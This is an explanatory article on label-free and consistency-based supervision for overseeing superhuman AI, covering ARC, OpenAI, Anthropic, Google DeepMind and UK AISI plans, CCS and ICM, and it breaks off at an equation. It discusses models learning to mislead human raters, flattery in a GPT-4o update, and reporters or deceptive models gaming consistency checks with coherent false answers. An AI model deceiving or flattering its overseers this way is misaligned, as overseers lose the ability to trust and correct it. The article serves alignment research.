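# Label-Free Supervision in Plans for Overseeing Superhuman AI

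## What is label-free supervision, and why would superhuman AI need it?

Label-free supervision means training or testing an AI system on a task without supplying correct answers for that task. It usually relies instead on checking whether the system's own answers are consistent with each other. For example, a system that says a claim is true should say the claim's negation is false, and a system that ranks essay A above essay B should do so regardless of which essay it sees first. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend, took up the idea because they expect future systems to do work that people cannot grade or supply correct answers for.

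### How human judgement enters training

Developers build an assistant from a base model, a language model trained only to predict text. A base model can continue a legal brief or a computer program, but it does not readily follow instructions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company trains ChatGPT by first fine-tuning a base model on ideal responses from people or existing models, then using reinforcement learning. During this second stage, the model writes answers, OpenAI scores them with reward signals, and each update makes high-scoring answers more likely.

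In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores are based on human ratings. People cannot rate every answer in a long training run, so developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict the ratings and use its predictions as scores. A reward model will score any string of words, sensible or not. Developers therefore penalise the language model for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains.

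Training on human ratings works well while raters can tell good behaviour from bad. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which they cannot, where a superhuman assistant writes a million lines of very complicated code. Reviewers cannot reliably tell whether the code does what the user wanted, whether it is safe to run, or whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. A rater may then mark down a correct answer because it is hard to follow and mark up a wrong one because it looks convincing. Training on those ratings favours answers that convince raters, whether or not they are correct.

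Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that a program can compare a mathematical answer with a known solution or run tests on code, and that reinforcement learning has made much of its recent progress on such tasks. Open-ended questions, creative writing and long chains of actions cannot be checked this way.

The best-known experiment on how often ratings mislead is weaker than it looks. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024), evaluators had three to ten minutes to judge answers about long passages and solutions to programming problems. After RLHF, approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points while correctness barely changed. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose from 41% to 65% and from 47% to 70% in two question-answering set-ups, and from 30% to 48% in programming.

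But Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found that the training code had cut the passages so short that about 86 to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model never saw the passage. When they re-ran one of the setups with full passages and a newer model, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% and the effect disappeared. The original numbers are therefore unreliable, but they are not fully refuted because Chandna, Fluri and Carroll did not repeat the human study.

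The same critics accept that optimizing for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and they say production systems have already shown it. OpenAI described one such case in 2025. That April it released an update to GPT-4o, trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, that flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. Standard evaluations looked good and trial users liked the model, although some expert testers felt something was off. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after the release. Flattery is easy to recognize once people look for it, but the worry about superhuman systems concerns errors nobody would recognize.

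### Four responses

Researchers have proposed four ways around the problem, which differ mainly in where the labels come from. Two use labels on the hard task: one improves the labels, and the other gets more out of bad ones. Ansh, in a LessWrong post, treats these two as independent and compatible. The other two use no labels on the hard task. Easy-to-hard generalization uses labelled examples of an easier task, and unsupervised elicitation uses only unlabelled examples of the hard one. Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) study both in *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*.

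| Response | Human input that remains | What must hold for it to work |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen the overseer (scalable oversight: AI critics, debate, splitting tasks into parts) | Human judgement of the hard task, with AI help | Checking is easier than producing, or the task splits into parts that people can check; the help keeps pace as the model improves |
| Generalize from weak labels (weak-to-strong generalization) | Fallible labels on the hard task | The model already has the ability, and training draws it out without also teaching the supervisor's mistakes |
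| Generalize from easy tasks (easy-to-hard generalization) | Reliable labels on easier tasks | Whatever the model learns from the easy tasks also decides the hard ones |
| Use no labels (unsupervised elicitation) | A task description, some consistency rules, and a decision about which answers count as true | Truth stands out in the model's representation of the data; the examples mix true and false; the model can answer the questions |

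The last three rows share the premise that the model already knows the answers, meaning only that suitable training would bring out accurate ones. Burns and colleagues reason that a model able to write complicated code should also know whether that code follows the user's instructions, so a supervisor only has to elicit this knowledge. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) makes the same assumption about correctness, truthfulness and helpfulness. If it fails for some task, a label-free method has no knowledge to elicit. Strengthening the overseer depends less on the premise, because people with good help can correct a model that is wrong.

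Using no labels requires the most conditions to hold. The hardest to guarantee is salience, which is how strongly a concept stands out in the model's representation of the data. If the data are political statements, a model may separate left from right more sharply than true from false, and an algorithm that looks for the cleanest division will then sort by politics. The classes also need to be balanced, and they are not in a search for malicious code, where nearly every example is harmless. The model may also have no answer to a vague research question, and a good method should then return low confidence.

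Ansh raises a different doubt about easy-to-hard generalization, suggesting that the fields humans can evaluate may not be the easier ones. Designing secure cryptographic protocols could be as hard as alignment research, but people have put far more labour into cryptography. On this view, developers should train on difficult work that people can grade well and hope that the result generalizes to other subjects, which he expects to be easier than generalizing to harder work.

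### Three uses of consistency

Plans for label-free supervision use consistency in ways that call for different amounts of trust.

Developers can use consistency as a training signal by having an algorithm search for a set of labels that agree with one another, then training on those labels as though they were correct. They can also use it as a regularizer, which adds a correction to labels from another source. Burns and colleagues use a similar method when they train a strong model on a weaker model's labels, adding a term to the objective that rewards confident predictions. This term rewards confidence rather than logical agreement, but it plays the same role because it needs no correct answers and the weak labels remain the main source of supervision. Finally, evaluators can use consistency as a test by asking the finished model related questions and counting contradictions.

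Testing is the safest of these uses because it is only meant to detect errors. If two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong, even if no answer key exists. Two answers that agree may both be wrong. A wrong training signal does more damage because the model learns the wrong concept. Training on a consistency rule also makes that rule less useful as a test, since the model will tend to pass the check whether or not its answers are true.

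### Why consistency cannot find the truth alone

Suppose we make two claims about a computer function. Claim A is that the function returns the right result for every input, and claim B is that it returns the right result for an empty list. Adding the negation of each gives four statements to label true or false, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 possible labellings. Only four of these give each claim and its negation opposite labels, and the rest are contradictory.

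| A | not A | B | not B | What the labelling amounts to | Allowed if A implies B? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True | False | True | False | The function always works | Yes |
| False | True | True | False | It handles the empty list and fails elsewhere | Yes |
| False | True | False | True | It fails on the empty list | Yes |
| True | False | False | True | It always works, yet fails on the empty list | No |

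A implies B because an empty list is one of the inputs, which rules out the last row. The three remaining labellings are all coherent, but only one describes the actual function, and we can't work out which one by logic alone.

Consistency leaves more possible labellings as the set of claims grows. Twenty unrelated claims and their negations can be labelled in about a trillion ways, and 2²⁰ of these, or roughly a million, are consistent. Further implications between claims would reduce that number, but someone has to know them. Wen and colleagues found detailed relations between examples hard to determine, so they settled for simple general rules, such as that two different answers to one problem cannot both be right.

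Consistency alone therefore cannot settle the labels, and the method of Wen and colleagues relies on the base model's own sense of which labels belong together. They illustrate it with four statements: that lying is more harmless than honesty, that hacking a program's tests is more harmless than writing correct code, and the reverse of each. Consistency again leaves four possible labellings. The base model's notion of harmlessness links honesty with correct code, so the label on one helps to predict the label on the other, and "true" for both is more likely than "false" for both. This singles out the sensible labelling, but only because the model already had the right concept and that concept was prominent. If a different concept had been prominent, the same procedure would have picked a different labelling.

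Human labels can also be coherent without being true. The same researchers asked five annotators to look at pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and identify the man's. The annotators' labels were perfectly consistent but 60% accurate, compared with 50% for random guessing. A language model with access to correct labels reached about 80%.

### What "label-free" leaves in

A method that uses no labels can still depend on people at several points, starting with the pretraining text, which people wrote. Burns and colleagues call this "pretraining leakage" and warn that it may make current experimental results look too good. Today's models have read human-level answers to the questions researchers ask them, whereas superhuman knowledge might be more hidden and harder to elicit. Lao (2026) makes a similar argument about image models in *Position*. An object appears in the middle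 of a photograph because a photographer framed it there and someone chose to include the picture in a dataset, so human intentions shape the model even though nobody labelled anything.

When a dataset contains several salient features, only the wording of the prompt directs an unsupervised method to the intended one. Wen, Ankner and colleagues acknowledge in *Unsupervised Elicitation*, a blog post on their method, that people must still supply a task description or a written set of principles, because the method gives only limited control over the resulting model. People also choose the contrasting answers ("Yes" and "No", or response A and response B) and the rules that link them.

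Once a method has divided a set of statements into two groups, somebody must decide which group is "true". The negation rule cannot settle this, because swapping "true" and "false" throughout still leaves every statement opposed to its negation. An implication helps a little. In the example above, swapping "true" and "false" in the second row produces the forbidden fourth row, but swapping them in the first row produces the third, which is allowed. In practice, researchers often use labels to decide. Canavan and colleagues, testing probes (small classifiers that read a model's internal activity), chose whichever direction better ranked true statements above false ones, which required knowing the answers.

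### Measuring success

Experiments on these methods need a scale, and the usual one is the performance gap recovered, or PGR. Burns and colleagues obtain it from three models. They fine-tune a small model on correct answers and let it label fresh examples: this is the weak supervisor. They fine-tune a large model, the student, on those imperfect labels. Then they fine-tune the large model on correct answers instead, which gives the ceiling, a stand-in for everything the large model can do on the task. The formula is

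$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

If the supervisor scores 70%, the ceiling is 90% and the student scores 80%, the student has closed 10 of the 20 points, so PGR is 0.5. A student that matches its supervisor gets 0, one that reaches the ceiling gets 1, and one that does worse than its supervisor gets a negative score. When the gap is narrow, small changes in the student's accuracy move PGR a lot. With a supervisor at 88% and a ceiling at 90%, a one-point change moves it by 0.5.

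All three scores require correct answers, so nobody can compute PGR on a task that people cannot grade. Experimenters instead hide answers they already have and treat the result as a rehearsal for such tasks. Burns and colleagues give one reason the rehearsal may be easier than the real problem. A future model will probably be able to predict in detail what a human would say, including mistakes, and could learn to reproduce it, while today's large models may not be able to predict a small model's errors nearly as well.

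## What role do the published alignment plans give it?

Between 2021 and 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) each published a plan or a research agenda for aligning AI systems that people can no longer supervise directly. None makes label-free supervision its main method. Most treat it as a correction to another kind of training, or as one idea among many. UK AISI gives it the most space, with a separate heading in a 2025 list of problems it wants researchers to work on.

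### ARC's penalty for inconsistent answers

The worry that a capable model will repeat human mistakes instead of reporting what it knows predates the weak-to-strong experiments. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) made this problem the centre of the research programme at ARC, an alignment theory non-profit. They imagine a room with a diamond, a security camera, and an AI called the predictor that forecasts what the camera will show. A second component, the reporter, reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People train the reporter on cases where they are confident of the answer.

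Two different reporters would pass that training. The "direct translator" finds the part of the predictor's internal state that represents the diamond and reports it. The "human simulator" predicts what a person watching the video would believe and reports that instead. They give the same answers until a robber tampers with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after the theft. The direct translator then answers that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator answers that it is safe.

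Christiano, Cotra and Xu look for a penalty that falls more heavily on the human simulator than on the direct translator. Such a penalty is a regularizer, because human answers remain the main source of supervision. One idea is to penalize computation, since simulating a person requires a lot of it, but this fails when the predictor is so large that translating its state requires even more. Another is to penalize reporters that rely on whatever the predictor works out last. The predictor has usually worked out where the diamond is before it produces the video, so the direct translator could stop earlier. The counterexample is a robber who tampers with the camera first and steals the diamond only if nobody could notice. Once the predictor has worked out that the tampering succeeds, people's belief that the diamond is safe is already predictable, so a bad reporter can answer "safe" before the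 predictor has worked out whether the theft happens.

The consistency penalty compares the reporter's answers across different inputs. Suppose two burglaries are nearly identical, except that the tampering is visible on video in only one of them. A reporter that mentions tampering only in that case is probably describing what people can see, although each answer looks fine alone. The hope was that checks like this would make human simulation harder. A human simulator treats each input separately. If trainers pick the comparison inputs at random, it would have to keep its answers consistent across an enormous number of possible situations, and answering honestly might then take the least work.

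The objection is that a bad reporter can play what Christiano, Cotra and Xu call the "look consistent game", giving whatever answers pass the checks people can apply. They suspect that a cheating strategy always exists, because otherwise consistency checks would determine the truth by themselves. Cheating may also take little computation. Its difficulty depends mostly on how people check for inconsistency, while honest translation takes more computation as the predictor grows. As an invented example, suppose that a consistent false story takes 1,000 units of computation whatever the predictor's size, and that translation takes one unit for every 100 variables in the predictor. Translation then takes less computation than the false story for a predictor with 50,000 variables (500 units), but more for one with 500,000 variables (5,000 units).

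ARC describes this argument as "very far from watertight" and thinks some check might still give honesty a large advantage. ARC also wanted a method that works in the worst case, no matter how training shapes the model, so one plausible failure was enough to count against an idea. A consistency penalty that fails this standard could still help with real models.

In ARC's larger plan, consistency is one candidate for solving the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, but the plan does not depend on it. The plan starts with a search for instructions that would let a person with AI help perform as well as a powerful but unaligned AI. Those instructions might be opaque, for example "run this physics simulation", so people need a way to translate the contents into concepts they care about, such as whether anyone in a predicted future is alive. This translation step is the problem of eliciting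 latent knowledge, and Christiano, Cotra and Xu believe it contains much of the difficulty. The assisted person then scores predicted futures, and developers train a reward model on the scores.

They also describe how more optimistic researchers expect to manage without a worst-case solution. One route is to train only weaker AI systems, using methods such as debate that break tasks into pieces people can understand, and have those systems help solve alignment. OpenAI's 2023 plan follows much the same route.

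### OpenAI's Superalignment team

On 5 July 2023, in *Introducing Superalignment*, OpenAI announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder and chief scientist, and Jan Leike, its head of alignment. The company promised the effort 20% of the computing power it had secured by then and set a four-year deadline for solving the core technical problems of aligning superintelligence. The plan was to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and then use it to align stronger systems.

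The announcement divides the work into training, validation and stress-testing. For training, AI systems would help evaluate other AI systems, and researchers would study how a model generalizes from tasks people can supervise to tasks they cannot. For validation, the team would automate the search for bad behaviour and for problems in a model's internals. For stress-testing, it would deliberately train misaligned models and confirm that its techniques detected them.

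The announcement does not mention consistency. It is short and its category of generalization is broad, so we can infer little from the omission about what the team thought of the idea. Leike gave more detail that summer in Daniel Filan's podcast episode *Superalignment with Jan Leike*. Asked to define scalable oversight, he described a portfolio of techniques that use AI to help humans evaluate difficult tasks. His examples included debate and recursive reward modelling, in which developers train helper models on simpler problems and use them to supervise harder ones. Both keep a human judge and give that judge better information, which label-free supervision does not do.

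The team's first paper, by Burns and colleagues, appeared that December and includes an appendix on how weak-to-strong generalization would fit into the plan. Researchers would use it in the training step to align the first model capable of automating alignment research. Supervisors would elicit a few specific abilities, such as judging whether a statement is true, whether an action endangers people, or whether code contains a backdoor. In the best case, the elicited ability would be robust enough to serve as a reward model. A less robust version might still be useful as an "oracle" that researchers question by hand.

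Consistency, broadly understood, appears twice in this plan. The first is the confidence term, a regularizer on the weak labels. The second is in a footnote, where Burns and colleagues say that ideally they would elicit several related concepts and verify that the answers agree. This test would catch a model that judges a program safe to run but also reports a backdoor in it.

The appendix also lists assumptions behind the plan, two of which matter even more for a method without labels. The first is that the model has a natural concept of something like honesty, close enough to what people mean that training can bring it out. Weak labels at least point towards the intended concept, whereas consistency rules are compatible with many others. The second is that base models will be highly intelligent but will not have long-term goals, and so will not be deceptive. A deceptive model could give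 false answers that agree with one another, as in ARC's game. Burns and colleagues also assume that capabilities will rise gradually and that moderately superhuman models will be enough to solve the remaining problems. They do not claim that any of these assumptions holds by default, and they want researchers to test them.

Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI in May 2024, and the company disbanded the team that month, less than a year after forming it. Much of the research programme continued elsewhere. By March 2025 Leike was co-leading the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, and he described his group as working on how to align an automated alignment researcher through scalable oversight, weak-to-strong generalization and robustness to jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into breaking its rules).

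### Anthropic and Google DeepMind in early 2025

In January 2025 Leike's new team published Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions*. Team members wrote up open problems they thought important, including some that Anthropic lacked the capacity to pursue. The post is therefore a better guide to what the team found interesting than to what the company would rely on.

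Its treatment of oversight starts from the gap between R*, the reward a perfect grader would give, and R, the reward real, fallible graders give. If graders accept a persuasive wrong answer, R is 1 and R* is 0. A model that can predict where R exceeds R* can learn to produce those answers, as a student might learn which wrong answers a less intelligent teacher will mark as correct. Collecting more grades from the same people would not help, because they would repeat the error.

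Anthropic suggests two broad responses. Developers can use AI assistance to build a better reward, for example by splitting up tasks or having AI systems debate, or they can keep the imperfect reward and hope that the model generalizes well from it. Anthropic mentions consistency under the second response, suggesting in one sentence that pressure to be self-consistent might help a strong model learn from weak labels. So it explicitly treats consistency as a regularizer.

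The section on honesty leaves more room for label-free methods. Its premise is that honest responses might share an identifiable structure, which could let researchers tell whether a model believes its own answer without knowing whether the answer is correct. It cites work including Collin Burns's 2022 scheme for finding truth without labels and probes that learn from labelled statements. Anthropic asks when such techniques are useful, particularly for models that have learned to give untruthful answers.

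The team also suggests a label-free test that doesn't rely on consistency. An anomaly detector flags inputs on which a model's internal computation looks unusual, and people then inspect and label them. This could catch a failure that nobody had thought to collect examples of, but unusual computation can also be harmless.

Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* proposes a way to test oversight methods that would suit label-free ones well. Researchers start with a task that has a trustworthy reward R* and add systematic errors to produce R. They make sure the model understands the errors, perhaps by describing some of them in its instructions. They then train on R, with or without the oversight method under study, and score the result against R*. This addresses a weakness in experiments with small supervisors and large students, where the student may be unable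 to predict its supervisor's mistakes.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (April 2025) is a far more detailed plan. Its first line of defence against misaligned models is "amplified oversight", another name for scalable oversight. The ideal is feedback as good as a person could give if they understood every reason behind the model's output and had unlimited time to reflect. Monitoring and computer security are the backup in case training produces a misaligned model anyway.

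Debate is the main example. Two copies of an AI system point out flaws in each other's output, and a human judges. For example, lawyers would need a very long time to check a contract of several thousand pages, but the second AI only has to point out a few bad lines, which they can check quickly. Debate works only if it is easier to refute a lie than to get away with one.

This method uses consistency to help expose dishonest debaters. When challenged about lost data, a dishonest debater might defend a program by saying that it accepts empty lists, and when challenged about crashes, by saying that it rejects them. Each statement may survive its own line of argument. A rule called cross-examination lets a debater erase the opponent's memory of the debate so far and ask for a yes or no on the disputed claim. The answer becomes part of the main debate, where a contradiction counts against the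 opponent. Consistency therefore contributes to the training signal, but a human judge still decides the outcome, so the method never has to treat consistent answers as true.

Google DeepMind's researchers discuss label-free methods on their own in part of a subsection on alternatives to better human oversight. They call unsupervised learning "another angle" and mention three versions. One enforces logical relations specific to a subject. Another looks for arbitrage, a set of bets that makes money whatever happens. For example, if a model gives both rain and no rain a 60% chance, it values a ticket that pays $1 if it rains at 60 cents, and a ticket that pays $1 if it doesn't at 60 cents too. Someone who sells it both tickets collects $1.20 and pays out $1 whatever the weather. The third is Burns's scheme, which relies on a claim and its negation having opposite truth values.

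They then give the objection that arbitrary features can satisfy the same logical rules and that, in experiments, the method found whatever feature was most salient in the data. They add a problem that better data would not fix. Language models can write in the voice of many characters, and a character's beliefs may be consistent too, so a coherent set of beliefs found by the algorithm is not guaranteed to be the model's own. If the algorithm finds the beliefs of a nineteenth-century doctor, its medical answers might agree with one another and still be wrong.

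The reason for preferring debate is mostly theoretical. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* says that amplified oversight is backed by theory as well as experiments, while progress on weak supervision and unsupervised learning would probably have to come from experiments alone. The experiments on debate are less encouraging. In the studies the paper reviews, debate often helped when the debaters had information that the judge lacked, though two early studies of this kind with human debaters found no significant gain. When judge and debaters saw the same information, debate did not significantly beat asking a weak judge model directly. Training debaters against each other improved the judge's accuracy by about 4%.

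Google DeepMind's researchers also acknowledge gaps that better human feedback may not fill. They cite ARC's work as a reason to think that some form of regularisation may be necessary. They add that a model may act on patterns that it learned from large amounts of data and that have no short description in words. Debate depends on arguments, so it may not reveal such patterns. A method that reads the model's internal verdict would not need the model to explain itself. This is probably the best argument for label-free elicitation that the plan supports, though the researchers do not make it.

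### The UK institute puts consistency on its list

UK AISI's alignment team also began with debate. *UK AISI Alignment Team* (Hilton, 2025) introduced its agenda in May 2025, with an initial focus on using scalable oversight to train honest AI systems. The team sketches safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, and looks for the steps nobody can yet support. It aims for "asymptotic guarantees", meaning proofs that a training process will produce the wanted behaviour given enough good human data, training time and model capacity.

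UK AISI acknowledges that debate is far from providing such a guarantee. A dishonest debater can quickly construct a long argument with a hidden flaw, and an honest opponent might need exponentially more time to find it. The agenda's open problems are largely about fixing difficulties like this one. They do not include label-free methods, but the team derived the list from a safety case for debate, so one would not expect it to include rival methods.

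By August 2025 the institute had published a broader agenda for the Alignment Project, its programme for funding outside research. UK AISI's *Methods for Post-training and Elicitation* has a section headed "Consistency Training (unsupervised Scalable Oversight)", which builds on the algorithm of Wen and colleagues. That algorithm searches for labels that predict one another well and are not contradictory. The companion page, UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning*, repeats the section and divides scalable oversight into adversarial games, such as debate, and unsupervised objectives, such as consistency training. This definition is wider than Leike's because the unsupervised objectives do not need a human to judge each answer.

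Of these plans, this one most clearly treats consistency as a training signal. It does so because nobody can grade a model's advice on designing an experiment until the experiment is over, which is too slow for training. Pfau, a member of the institute's alignment team, says more generally in the talk *Scaling Alignment Research via Safety Cases* that researchers lack adequate objectives for training on tasks without existing human labels.

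One open question in the agenda is whether consistency training can correct a model that starts out misaligned. Such a model might already have a coherent set of bad answers, and making its answers more consistent could entrench them. UK AISI warns that some methods of this kind could cause misalignment and wants ways to identify them in advance. It also asks whether techniques for updating beliefs across a network of related claims could help separate aligned solutions from misaligned ones.

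It is also unclear how many answers a consistency check has to cover. People can easily list close relatives of a short question, such as its negation, but the model itself would have to discover which other questions matter for a research plan. UK AISI says it is unknown whether, in practice, consistency within small groups of answers leads to consistency overall. Small-group consistency does not logically guarantee overall consistency. Suppose a model says that program A is faster than B, B is faster than C, and C is faster than A. Any two of these answers are compatible, but the three together are not. A loop of 101 such comparisons would pass every check that looked at 100 answers or fewer. Trained models might rarely produce long loops, but only experiments can establish that.

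A heading in a funding agenda is a request for research, and UK AISI requests research on many other topics. Its *Computational Complexity Theory*, for instance, invites work on formal guarantees and impossibility results for oversight methods. A LessWrong summary under the name of Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the May agenda, describes another UK AISI paper on having AI agents do empirical alignment work. OpenAI proposed something similar in 2023.

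### How the plans compare

Label-free methods had gained a somewhat larger role by August 2025, mainly at UK AISI and after Wen and colleagues published results close to those of training on correct labels. The laboratories' plans show no steady trend. Consistency was a candidate penalty in 2021, went unmentioned in OpenAI's 2023 announcement, and reappeared in a footnote that December. Anthropic gave it one sentence in 2025, and Google DeepMind gave it a paragraph, mostly about problems. The latest dated document compared here is from August 2025, so the comparison cannot show whether the role of these methods at the laboratories or UK AISI grew or shrank in 2026.

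| Plan | Date | Role of consistency or unsupervised elicitation | Main alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC, *Eliciting latent knowledge* | 2021 | Regularizer: a penalty for inconsistent answers across inputs, with a suspected way to cheat it | Any training strategy that makes a model report what it knows in the worst case |
| OpenAI, Superalignment announcement | July 2023 | Not mentioned | AI-assisted evaluation and generalization, leading to an automated alignment researcher |
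| Burns and colleagues, appendix | December 2023 | Regularizer (a reward for confidence, which is not a logical check) and a test, in a footnote | Training on weak labels |
| Anthropic, recommended directions | January 2025 | Regularizer for weak-to-strong training; unsupervised elicitation as one route to honesty | No single method; AI-assisted oversight and generalization get more space |
| Google DeepMind, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* | April 2025 | Part of the training signal inside debate; alone, "another angle" with serious objections | Amplified oversight, chiefly debate, backed by monitoring and security |
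| UK AISI, alignment team's agenda | May 2025 | Not mentioned | Debate, with asymptotic guarantees |
| UK AISI, Alignment Project | August 2025 | Training signal, as an open research problem | Debate and other adversarial games |

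## How much can be drawn out of a model with no labels at all?

In June 2025, Wen and colleagues introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), the algorithm behind UK AISI's interest in consistency training. On several benchmarks, it performed nearly as well as training on correct answers. An older algorithm, Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), had more modest results in 2022. CCS now matters mostly for its failures, because researchers criticized it thoroughly and some of their objections also apply to ICM.

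### Contrast-Consistent Search

Before a language model predicts the next word, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called hidden states. If some direction in the space of those numbers separates true statements from false ones, a small probe can use it to tell them apart. Researchers usually find such a direction with labelled examples. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) looked for one without using labels or changing the model in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*.

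Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS) starts from yes-no questions. "Are cats mammals?" becomes two texts, one ending in "Yes" and one ending in "No", which together form a contrast pair. CCS records the model's hidden state for each text. The two states differ because the texts end in different words, and also because one text is true and the other false. Only the difference in truth is useful, so CCS subtracts the average hidden state of all the "Yes" texts from the state of each "Yes" text, then does the same for the "No" texts. After this normalization, the final word no longer splits the texts into two groups.

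The subtraction can remove too much. If the right answer to 90% of the questions is "Yes", most of the "Yes" texts are true, so subtracting their average removes much of the truth signal along with the effect of the word. Burns and colleagues balanced their datasets, so the problem did not arise in their tests. A later forum post, *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search*, reports that imbalance can break the method.

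The probe converts each normalized state into a probability *p* that the text is true. Training adjusts the probe to make the following loss small, averaged over all questions, where *x*⁺ is the "Yes" text and *x*⁻ the "No" text:

$$L = \big[\,p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))\,\big]^2 + \min\{p(x^+),\, p(x^-)\}^2$$

The squared bracket is the consistency term, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The rest is the confidence term, which is zero when at least one of them is 0. Some invented values show why CCS needs both.

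| *p*("Yes") | *p*("No") | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |

The loss needs both the consistency term and the confidence term, because a probe can perfectly satisfy either one alone by giving the same useless answer to everything, such as 0.5 for consistency or 0 for confidence.

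Like any negation rule, the loss doesn't determine which of the two groups is the true one. Burns and colleagues computed accuracy both ways on the test set and kept the higher figure. This uses a little information from the labels and means that no probe can score below 50%. They sketch a way to choose without labels, using conjunctions. The idea is presumably that "A and B" is true less often than A alone, so the group that conjunctions rarely fall into must be the true one.

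The researchers tested CCS with six models on ten datasets that covered film and product reviews, news topics, story endings, reading comprehension and common sense. They left one model out of the averages because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. Over the other five, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy. Asking the models directly averaged 67.2%, with the threshold adjusted so that half the answers came out each way, and a probe trained on correct labels averaged 83.7%. CCS therefore closed 4 points, or about a quarter, of the gap between direct questioning and the trained probe. Results varied widely by model, from a gain of nearly 13 points on T5 to a loss of 2 on RoBERTa.

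Burns and colleagues also tested whether CCS could find what a model represents as true when its output is false. They put wrongly answered questions before the real one, expecting the model to keep answering wrongly. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy dropped from 80.4% to 70.9% when it was asked directly, while CCS stayed above 82%. This looks like the result one would want for oversight, but a footnote reports that a prefix of correctly answered questions had a similar effect. The prefix may therefore have lowered accuracy just by being unusual, without pushing the model towards falsehood.

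### Features that fit the loss and are not truth

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss does not single out truth. For any yes-no property *h* of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, a probe can give the "Yes" text the value *h* (1 or 0) and the "No" text the value 1 − *h*. The bracket in the consistency term is then *h* − (1 − (1 − *h*)), which is 0. One of the two values is always 0, so the confidence term is also 0. The probe therefore has the lowest possible loss, even though its verdicts have nothing to do with the answers.

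The proof establishes only that such probes exist. A linear probe on hidden states may be unable to compute whether the number of letters is even, and training may never find a probe that does. Which probe training finds depends on what stands out in the hidden states, so the question has to be settled by experiment.

In one experiment, Farquhar and colleagues gave Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, film reviews and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Probes that had sorted the reviews well by sentiment now did no better than chance. Many of the CCS probes separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly, but others did not, although the runs differed only in their random starting values. In another experiment, each prompt included the opinion of an invented expert, Alice, which the researchers had chosen by coin toss. The probes predicted Alice's opinion instead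 of the sentiment.

Examples in real datasets don't end in "Banana", and the researchers point out that in the Alice experiment the probe may only detect whether the word in her opinion matches the word in the answer. To avoid this, their next experiment described Alice as someone who always misclassifies texts about companies because she dislikes capitalism, without stating her view of the text in question. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave her wrong answer on companies and the right answer on everything else. Simpler methods mostly still gave the right answers, so the failure is less uniform than with "Banana", but it is closer to what alignment researchers fear, a method that extracts somebody's beliefs instead of the facts. Ordinary variations in wording also mattered. On questions about common misconceptions, accuracy improved when the prompt included an instruction to interpret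 each question literally, and nobody has a principled reason to choose one wording over another.

The consistency term may also contribute little. Burns and colleagues tested a method without it, in which they subtracted the "No" state from the "Yes" state in each pair and used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the direction along which these differences vary most. This method averaged 70.1% accuracy and a clustering variant averaged 70.2%, compared with 71.2% for CCS. Emmons (2023), in *Contrast Pairs Drive the Empirical Performance of Contrast Consistent Search (CCS)*, concluded that the contrast pairs account for nearly all of CCS's performance.

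Farquhar and colleagues read the similarity as evidence that consistency does little, since PCA ignores it. Emmons gives a derivation, which he credits to Nora Belrose, that complicates this. Let *X* and *Y* be the scores of the "Yes" and "No" texts along some direction. Normalization makes both averages zero, so the variance that PCA maximizes is

$$\mathrm{Var}(X - Y) = \mathbb{E}[X^2] + \mathbb{E}[Y^2] - 2\,\mathbb{E}[XY]$$

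The squares are large when scores are extreme, which favors confidence, and the last term raises the total when *X* and *Y* have opposite signs, which favors consistency. PCA on contrast pairs therefore favors both properties without anyone specifying them. Either way, most of the benefit came from people writing out each question with its two opposite answers, and from truth happening to be the largest difference left after normalization. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) describes this second condition as an implicit assumption of CCS.

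### Internal Coherence Maximization

ICM works with the model's predictions, not its hidden states, and asks for much more than agreement between a claim and its negation. It starts from unlabelled statements, for example "Response A is more helpful and harmless than Response B", and searches for a set of True and False labels that fit together as a whole. Wen and colleagues measure the fit with what they call mutual predictability:

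$$\mathcal{P}_\theta(D) = \sum_i \log P_\theta\big(y_i \mid x_i,\; D \setminus (x_i, y_i)\big)$$

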